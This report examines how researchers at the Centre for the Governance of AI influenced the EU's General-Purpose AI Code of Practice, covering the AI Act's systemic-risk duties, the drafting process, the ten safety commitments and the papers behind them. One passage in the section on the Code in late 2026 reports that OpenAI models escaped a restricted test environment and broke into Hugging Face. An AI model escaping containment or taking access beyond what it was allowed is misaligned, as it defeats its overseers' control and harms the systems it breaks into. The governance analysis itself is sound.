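# The Centre for the Governance of AI and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

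## What is the Code of Practice, and how was it written?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large, multi-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. It explains how these companies, which EU law calls providers, can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and summer 2025, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One of the experts, Markus Anderljung, is research director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in London whose staff had already published on many of the topics the Code covers. Judging how far GovAI's ideas shaped the text requires knowing what the law had settled before drafting began, who could propose wording,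 and who decided on it.

### The law behind the Code

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that learns from a large amount of data, displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model has to meet rules on transparency and copyright. A much smaller group has further duties because its models carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces these duties and the definition of systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale to whatever others build on the models.

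Under Article 51, a model falls into the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The threshold is meant to pick out the leaders. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an official question-and-answer document, described the developers of such models as "a handful of companies".

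The drafters of the safety rules doubted that the compute threshold would keep limiting the rules to a few companies. In a statement printed with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had always assumed 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and that they had repeatedly told the Commission's AI Office so. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested, among other things, a new threshold, a quick way for providers to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and criteria other than compute. Only the Commission, not the drafters, had the power to amend the threshold. A year later, the European Commission's *Article 51* still gave it as 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

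Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
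- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The Code is meant to clarify this, and because the Act is so brief, the Code's drafters had a lot of discretion.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and Article 55 allows a provider to rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request) appears. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and submit them to the Commission for assessment. The main attraction of signing is therefore that a company need not devise its own way to demonstrate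 compliance. The European Commission (2025) also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which it said would bring more predictability and less administrative work.

A signatory could in principle follow the Code and still be in breach of the Act. The Code's own objectives, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET described the legal protection as a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 grants that presumption only for harmonised standards.

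### From call to final text

The AI Office launched the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants. Model providers, other businesses, civil society organisations, rightsholders and academics had until 25 August to apply. The call set out roles that stayed the same throughout the process (European Commission, 2024). Successful applicants would form a plenary and comment on drafts. The AI Office would appoint chairs and vice-chairs from among the independent experts who applied, and they would synthesise the comments. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, while also considering geographical and gender diversity.

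Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off plenary on 30 September 2024, and the consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions by then (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). The plenary split into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, Group 2 with identifying and assessing systemic risk, Group 3 with technical measures to reduce it, and Group 4 with governance, meaning how a company should organise itself to manage such risk. Groups 2, 3 and 4 contributed to a single text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Its title page lists nine people, a chair and two vice-chairs for each of these groups, including Anderljung as a vice-chair of Group 4. The other four of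 the thirteen drafters worked on transparency and copyright.

Providers also met the chairs and vice-chairs separately, in a workshop on 23 October 2024, before any draft existed. Further workshops followed in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies these separate meetings on the grounds that providers are the Code's main addressees. The talks took place under Chatham House rules, so nobody could attribute a remark to the company that made it. The AI Office circulated high-level minutes to the whole plenary, so other participants could learn what had been discussed, but not necessarily who had argued for it.

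The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, and the plenary met on the 22nd. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gave 28 November as the deadline for comments. Participants sent 354 written submissions. Over the same weeks, the drafters presented their work to national experts on the AI Board, the body that represents the 27 member states, and to members of the European Parliament.

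The second draft appeared on 19 December, three weeks after the comments closed. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the drafters mostly clarified the text, added detail and tried to make the burden proportionate, for example to the size of the provider. They also rearranged it into objectives, commitments and measures, and added some preliminary performance indicators. Written feedback ran until 15 January 2025, with another week of working-group meetings and another set of provider workshops.

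The third draft, due in mid-February, came out on 11 March. It had two commitments for all providers and sixteen more on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission said this was the last drafting round. Participants could comment in writing until 30 March, and the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models.

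The Commission first expected a final text in April 2025, then in May. It came on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the Code to 13 independent experts, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The final text had ten safety commitments, down from sixteen. It came more than three months after the last deadline for written comments, and that period is the most obscure part of the process for anyone trying to trace where a passage came from.

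A researcher in the plenary who wanted a stricter rule on testing could speak in the Group 2 meeting, answer the chairs' questions in a live poll, or submit a written proposal. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allowed two weeks after a meeting for written proposals. The chairs and vice-chairs then considered the proposal alongside everyone else's, what providers had told them in the workshops, and what member states had told them through the AI Board. The researcher learned the outcome when the next draft appeared, and could then try again.

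A vice-chair read those submissions and helped decide which of them changed the text. This gave a vice-chair much more influence than making a submission did, but that influence was also limited. Each vice-chair of the safety chapter was one of nine people named on it, and the drafters wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. The Commission and the AI Board then had to judge whether the finished Code was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission would have issued its own common rules.

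### The ten safety and security commitments

The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright, with one commitment each, apply to every signatory that provides a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, who commit to the following:

1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a written policy for managing systemic risk, and send it to the AI Office.
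2. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
3. Analyse each of those risks, partly by testing the model.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide by them whether to proceed.
5. Apply safety mitigations throughout the model's life.
6. Secure the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. Send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing the model on the market.
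8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk across the company, with the resources and the risk culture to match.
9. Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
10. Keep records of how all this is done, and publish summaries where necessary.

Some of these follow closely from Article 55. The ninth restates the duty to report incidents, and the sixth restates the duty of cybersecurity. But Article 55 does not mention a written framework, criteria for acceptable risk, or who inside a company is responsible for what. Those elements were added during drafting, so they are better places to look for the influence of outside research.

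Each commitment contains more detailed measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists filtering, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages as mitigations. According to the overview, signatories must report an incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days and keep records of risk management for at least ten years. The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. CSET regretted that signatories are required to publish summaries only under limited conditions, which leaves outsiders little to scrutinise.

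### The Code in late 2026

The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta, which is bound by the Act whether or not it signs the Code, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, it still had not signed a year later.

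The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories work on applying the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed clauses that would let a provider change its safety approach because a competitor has released a capable but potentially unsafe model. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office insisted that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need safeguards.

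During the regime's first year, providers had duties but could not be penalised for breaching them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents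 and of what they had changed in response, according to press coverage summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

In one of those incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case fell into a grey area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Code goes further, since its signatories recognise that they should also assess risk during development. Staffing is also a constraint. The drafters had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Soares reports that in July 2026 the unit had 38, and that the Commission had proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office as a whole, subject to the 2027 budget.

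## What part did GovAI researchers play?

Markus Anderljung was the only GovAI employee who helped write the Code. His colleagues advised the Commission on a related question, and former visiting researchers took jobs at the AI Office. Several of the other drafters had written papers with GovAI staff.

### A small organisation with company contacts

GovAI has worked on AI policy since 2016. It began at the University of Oxford and later operated under the legal and financial umbrella of Effective Ventures, a charity. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it became fully independent in 2024, as a US non-profit with a British subsidiary. The British staff moved from Oxford to London in April 2025, late in the drafting of the Code.

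GovAI grew from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting visiting researchers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts GovAI's spending for 2025 at $11.9 million, almost double the $6.07 million it spent in 2024. The money comes from donations. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Longview Philanthropy gave in both years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. None of the donors GovAI names is an AI company, though some of its donors in 2024 were anonymous. GovAI acknowledged that it depended on a fairly small number of funders and wanted more.

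GovAI's contact with AI companies is mainly about their safety frameworks, which are the companies' written policies on severe risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks. GovAI researchers then published research on how to design them and gave feedback on the frameworks of some of the companies, which they did not name. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute hosted a conference on the subject, with 100 attendees from the companies, universities and civil society, and presentations of 51 papers. GovAI continued to advise companies through 2025.

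The first draft of the Code came out in the same month as that conference. Companies, researchers and officials were exchanging ideas about safety frameworks while the drafters were writing, so it is hard to trace any one idea to its source. A clause that resembles a GovAI paper might have come from that paper, from a company's framework that GovAI had commented on, or from a company that had thought of it independently.

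### Anderljung as vice-chair

Anderljung was previously seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, where he advised on British AI regulation, and worked as a consultant at EY in Sweden. By the time the AI Office chose its drafters, he had co-written papers on regulating advanced AI, risk thresholds and how to grade companies' safety frameworks.

The Commission announced the drafters on 30 September 2024, with short biographies that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament and a fellow at Stanford, chaired Anderljung's group, Working Group 4. The other vice-chair was Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Anderljung's biography mentions GovAI only as a past employer. This looks like an editing slip, because GovAI's own version has nearly the same sentence about past jobs but also gives the current post.

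In its *Call for Expression of Interest*, the European AI Office said chairs and vice-chairs would synthesise comments, moderate discussions, set agendas and report on progress. The work was unpaid, and the AI Office warned applicants to expect weekly commitments and some intensive periods until April 2025.

In practice, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, a Euronews opinion article published before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer called the future chairs and vice-chairs "de facto pen holders" with a lot of influence.

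The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists all 13 drafters and their working groups, but not which parts Anderljung wrote. The best available guide is the remit of his group, Working Group 4, which covered company governance and the tracking and reporting of serious incidents. Of the ten final commitments, those on responsibility within the company and on incident reporting are closest to that remit. A resemblance to GovAI research in those two areas is somewhat stronger evidence of his influence than one in cybersecurity, which belonged to Working Group 3. But Schaake and Reuel worked on the same material, and all nine drafters of the safety chapter put their names to the whole chapter.

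Anderljung appears to have published no account of the drafting. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*, a staff profile, mentions his role in half a sentence, and the annual reports add only that the Code details how companies could meet their obligations in practice. The closest thing to an account is the drafters' joint introduction to the third draft, in which they conceded that the text still lacked "the level of clarity and coherence that we expect" in the final version.

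Anderljung took part as an individual, not on GovAI's behalf. The AI Office invited academics and independent experts on that basis. GovAI likewise attributes policy advice to the individual researchers who give it.

### Advice on which models the Act covers

Other GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, almost exactly the drafting period, and worked closely with the AI Office. It published six reports from this work in October 2025. They cover compute thresholds, how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can reveal about systemic risk, and how to account for a model's reach.

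GovAI has not said which staff took part or what they worked on. Its most likely contribution is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report on compute. One of the report's four authors, Lennart Heim, had written a 2024 paper on the same subject with Leonie Koessler, which GovAI counts among its publications. But the shared topic and author do not establish that this report was GovAI's contribution. GovAI researchers also published on developers who modify other companies' models, a topic close to that of another of the six reports.

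Erben and colleagues proposed that a company should have to notify the Commission that a model will pass the threshold once it commits resources to the main training run, before training starts. They also proposed regular reviews to keep the threshold up to date. The expert work informed the Commission's guidelines on the scope of providers' obligations, which are separate from the Code. Any contribution GovAI staff made here affected which companies have to assess systemic risk far more than it affected what the Code requires of those companies.

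### Former colleagues and co-authors

GovAI also trains people who go on to work in government. In 2024 it hosted 36 fellows for three months each and supported 14 research scholars, who hold one-year visiting positions. GovAI reports that people from both programmes moved to the AI Office that year, but doesn't name them or describe their duties. There is no public evidence that any of them worked on the Code there, though they could have.

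The links to other drafters are better documented because they produced publications. Reuel had written *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, who went on to lead GovAI's risk management team and now publishes as Jonas Freund. Reuel was also a lead author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, to which Anderljung and GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, contributed. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of Working Group 3, wrote two papers in 2024 with Anderljung and GovAI's Alan Chan on how to identify and monitor AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which the three wrote with others, came out on 17 January 2025, between the second and third drafts.

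There were other ties between GovAI researchers and the Code's chairs and vice-chairs. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency, wrote a paper on mitigations for systemic risk with GovAI's Noemi Dreksler and others. Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, chair and vice-chair of Working Group 3, led the *International AI Safety Report*. Garfinkel and another GovAI researcher helped write its 2025 edition.

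Most of these papers are not closely related to the Code. The one on ethics boards is closer because it covers how a company governs itself, which was the subject of Working Group 4. Co-authorship also complicates any claim about GovAI's influence. An idea from a paper that Reuel co-wrote is as much Reuel's as GovAI's, and Reuel could have brought it to the drafting without Anderljung's help.

GovAI's 2024 report lists four formal comments to US agencies, but neither it nor the 2025 report lists a submission on the drafts of the Code. Chan has engaged with a different EU code, which is about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

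### The dispute over who should hold the pen

The argument over the drafters began before they were named. In their Euronews article, Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Cornelia Kutterer, a consultant and adviser to the non-profit SaferAI, argued that the chairs' independence was crucial to the code's credibility because companies would dominate the process anyway through their extra workshops with the chairs. They had in mind the EU's 2018 code on disinformation. Auditors had found its first version weak, and the Commission later pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair.

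Zenner and Kutterer also argued for appointing a good number of experts from outside the EU, alongside strong European representation. Many of the leading specialists in AI safety worked elsewhere, and the Act requires the Code to take international approaches into account. They expected internationally known drafters to give the Code more legitimacy and make it easier for foreign companies to accept.

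In late September Voss and two other MEPs, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, each from a different political group, put a written question to the Commission. They asked how it was choosing the chairs and how those chairs could deliver an adequate Code in so little time (Kroet, 2024, *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*). Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs responsible for AI models' code*, added that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The Commission had not replied when it announced the names a few days later. *Written questions of Svenja Hahn*, on Parltrack, a database on the European Parliament, has an entry on the same subject dated 5 December 2024, which may be the original question or a follow-up.

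The MEPs wrote before the announcement, so they cannot have been objecting to Anderljung or anyone else on the list. Later, in March 2025, Hahn and van Sparrentak were among the signatories of *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Vitanov, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which complained to the responsible commissioner about the content of the draft, including a set of risks that companies could choose whether to assess.

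The appointments partly met what Zenner and Kutterer had asked for. Going by the nationalities in the announcement, ten of the 13 appointees came from EU countries, but at least eight worked at institutions in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. Working Group 4's three drafters, Schaake, Anderljung and Reuel, were all Europeans employed outside the EU.

The European AI Office's call required a chair or vice-chair to have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality. Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests connected with the drafting and undertake to act in the public interest. The AI Office reserved the right to publish the declarations. People who had publicly argued for particular rules were still eligible. Applicants could use their publications to demonstrate expertise, so a record like Anderljung's counted in their favour.

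Later complaints about outside influence on the Code were about companies. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that parts of civil society accused the drafters and the AI Office of giving US technology firms privileged access. Other critics thought the speed of the process and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. Neither Chatham House nor Kroet mentions GovAI, its funders or its advice to companies.

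### How to grade a resemblance

In GovAI's 2024 annual report, Garfinkel counted the Code among the initiatives that had drawn on its researchers' "outputs and expertise". That is hardly in doubt, since a GovAI researcher was among the drafters. But Garfinkel was writing in early 2025, before the Code was finished, and did not point to any particular passage.

A passage of the Code can match an earlier GovAI proposal without having been influenced by it. This report calls each match a trace and grades the evidence for influence. A trace is documented if a drafter or the text itself credits the GovAI source. It is plausible if GovAI researchers made a distinctive proposal before the draft in which the passage first appears. It is weak if the idea was already common by then.

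The duty to have a written safety framework shows why common ideas need their own grade. GovAI researchers had written about such frameworks before the first draft, so their work could have influenced it. But the companies had already promised at Seoul to write these frameworks, and any of the 13 drafters could have taken the idea from there. A more specific proposal, such as an unusual deadline or a particular division of duties between a board and its auditors, would be harder to explain this way.

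Dates can also rule out tracing an idea in the Code to a GovAI paper. If the paper appeared only after the draft of the Code that it resembles, the researchers may have taken the idea from that draft.

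## Does the Code assess systemic risk as GovAI researchers had proposed?

The Code's approach to assessing systemic risk is largely the one GovAI researchers had proposed. A company judges whether a model is safe enough to release by comparing the model's capabilities with tiers set in advance, then justifies the decision to the AI Office. GovAI researchers had made similar recommendations in four papers published between June and October 2024, before the Code's first draft. Anderljung co-wrote all four, so at least one of the Code's drafters knew the proposals well. But companies, governments and other academics were recommending many of the same things at the time. The Code's measures cite a RAND report on protecting models from theft but no GovAI paper, so none of the traces discussed here counts as documented.

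### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared two ways to limit the risk of serious harm that a company accepts when it releases a powerful model. A risk threshold states directly how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. Once a model can do it, the company has to add safeguards before going further.

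Risk thresholds deal with what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies decide what risk is acceptable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds, with risk estimates as a secondary input.

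To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It maps the steps from the model's capabilities to such an attack, and estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. A model that only repeats textbook material would barely change their chances, but one that can troubleshoot laboratory work would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. That adds about 20 in 100,000 overall, which is twenty times the limit. So the company sets its capability threshold at laboratory troubleshooting and designs a test for it. If a model passes the test, the company needs safeguards that deny the model's help to at least 95 percent of these groups, which brings the added risk back down to 1 in 100,000. Since every number in the chain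 is a guess, the company would be wise to aim higher than 95 percent.

The final text of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, takes a similar approach. Companies must model how each systemic risk could arise and estimate its probability and severity. They must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities, and companies may add risk estimates. Companies describe the safeguards needed for each tier. They must also justify why their tiers keep risk acceptable, and may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

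The Code is less strict than the paper about how companies define acceptable risk. A company can express its risk estimate as a word like "moderate" and never has to state what probability of a given harm it would accept. Koessler and colleagues also thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, whereas the Code leaves this to each company. They also warned that if companies treat the models they expect from rivals as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The Signatory Taskforce's debate about competitors' releases concerns a related problem.

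The evidence that the paper influenced the tiers is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already used capability thresholds in their own frameworks, and in commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies named both capabilities and risk estimates as possible bases for thresholds. The duty to estimate probability and severity follows from the Act's own definition of risk. The duty to justify the tiers in terms of acceptable risk is closer to the paper's main argument. It is only just plausible that the paper influenced this duty, because the Seoul commitments also tied thresholds to the point where risk becomes intolerable.

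### What a safety framework should contain

The tiers go into the company's safety framework, which Commitment 1 requires it to write, follow and keep up to date. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed a way for outsiders to judge such frameworks. At the time, only four companies had published one. Graders give each framework a mark from A to F on seven criteria, guided by 21 indicators. The rubric contains no model commitments that the drafters could have copied, but most of its criteria have some counterpart in the Code.

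| Criterion | Question for graders | Nearest rule in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | The company must justify how its tiers do this. |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty, through safety margins, overlapping measures, stress tests and revisions? | Safety margins and regular reassessment, but no stress test of the framework itself. |
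| Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | Management must oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. |
| Compliance | Is it clear who is responsible, and will they do it? | The framework must describe who is responsible for what. |
| Empowerment | Do these people have enough resources and autonomy? | The duty on resources applies here too. Staff independence is only an example of a healthy risk culture. |
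| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The public gets a summary, and only where necessary. |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and audit its use? | Commitment 1 requires neither. |

Most of these matches are loose. Almost any rule about company safety policies would cover responsibility and resources. Alaga and colleagues themselves pointed to earlier recommendations by the UK government and by METR, an organisation that helped popularise safety frameworks.

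The most distinctive match is in the review that companies must carry out at least every 12 months, which separately assesses whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has adhered to it. Two of the three groups of criteria proposed by Alaga and colleagues are similar: effectiveness (would the framework work if the company followed it?) and adherence (will the company follow it?). The third, assurance by outsiders, has no equivalent in the review. It is plausible that this grouping influenced the Code, although auditors in other fields also distinguish between how well a company designs a control and how well it applies it.

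The safety margin is weaker evidence of the rubric's influence, because such margins are standard in engineering and the drafters could have thought of them without the rubric. Alaga and colleagues suggested that companies could introduce safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, or use stronger ones than it strictly needs. The Code is more detailed, requiring the margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents.

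### Safety cases and Model Reports

A framework covers all of a company's most advanced models. For an individual model, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

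A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrated with a sketch for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account:

- The objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- The argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
- The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much the system could improve after release.
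- The scope states when the argument applies. In the sketch, it includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements, and the developer needs a new safety case once the system outgrows that buffer.

As models become more dangerous, developers will no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm. They will instead have to argue that their safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted, and in 2024 there were no established methods for showing either. Buhl and colleagues wanted companies to start writing safety cases anyway, because practice would improve the methods, but advised decision-makers not to rely on them yet. They reported that critics in other industries think safety cases create false assurance. Most practitioners believe safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

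Commitment 7 of the Code requires some of the same things, though it does not use the term. The company's Model Report must contain a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Even if none does, it must generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

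The Code lets the company choose the form of its justification, while a safety case would have to break the company's claim into parts and link each part to evidence. The AI Office also does not approve the report before release, whereas a nuclear regulator has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version.

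The general idea of justifying a model's safety is weak evidence of GovAI's influence, because it had many advocates by autumn 2024. Clymer and colleagues had published on safety cases for AI earlier that year, and Buhl and colleagues cited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Bengio among those already interested. Bengio, who also helped draft the Code, could have introduced the idea without GovAI's help. Pairing a justification with the conditions that would invalidate it is a more specific match and plausibly reflects GovAI's influence, though Buhl and colleagues had taken the practice of updating safety cases from older work in safety engineering.

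According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* used Buhl's and Clymer's papers to define safety cases. This suggests that Bengio's team knew the GovAI paper, but not that anyone used it in drafting the Code. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also says that work on safety cases for AI alignment pays too little attention to risks over the whole life of a system. The Code's rules on updates partly address this problem.

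### How much to leave to the company

A regulator can require AI systems to be safe and secure, which is a principle, or require companies to train models by a particular method, which is a rule. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended starting mainly with principles, supervising companies closely, and adding rules as good practice becomes clearer. The risks were poorly understood and many safety methods were new, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. Companies also knew more than regulators, who would find it easier to judge a company's methods than to prescribe them.

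Companies may use this freedom to do as little as possible. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, but did not think this clearly favoured rules, since a company can also follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. They wanted even voluntary standards to avoid too much detail. One exception was reporting, where they thought regulators could already specify what information companies should provide.

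The Code broadly fits this advice. Safety mitigations must be "appropriate", and the Code gives examples, such as filtering training data, but requires none of them. The reporting rules are much more specific. After learning that its model was involved, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. A Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

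The drafts are harder to compare on this point because the drafters kept changing the structure. The second draft was more detailed than the first. The final text has fewer commitments than the third draft, but its measures and appendices still contain many rules. In any case, the link to GovAI's proposals is weak, because scholars of regulation have debated principles and rules for decades and companies had their own reasons to ask for flexibility.

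The approach also depends on conditions that may not last. Schuett and colleagues assumed that only a handful of rich companies would be covered, and urged governments to build expertise quickly. The drafters likewise wrote for a small group of providers. Much of the work of the AI Office's safety unit is to decide whether what a company calls appropriate is in fact appropriate, but a year later the unit was still far smaller than the drafters had asked for.

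### What experts thought would work

Noemi Dreksler of GovAI also helped conduct a survey that asked experts which safeguards would reduce systemic risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. The respondents rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk and then picked the ten they thought would work best together.

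Eight measures stood out. The percentages below show the share of respondents who agreed that each measure would be effective, from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Agreement | In the final Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Largely. Companies report serious incidents to the authorities. |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Yes. |
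| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% | Partly. There are exceptions to the use of outside evaluators. |
| Outside assessment of how companies test | 63–83% | Partly. Companies obtain external assurance "as appropriate". |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Partly. It appears among examples of a healthy risk culture. |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% | Largely, with some choice of structure. |
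| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Only as an example of a mitigation. |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | Partly. Companies set the limits themselves. |

The Code therefore covers all eight in some form, but often makes them optional or leaves the company in charge. The drafters pointed to gaps in the existing law on whistleblowers and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

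The survey is weak evidence that GovAI influenced the Code. It is dated 14 November 2024, the day the Code's first draft came out, and its measures came from existing literature. Article 55 already required risk assessment and incident reporting. According to a footnote, the study began before its co-author Bommasani took a role in the Code and was unrelated to that role.

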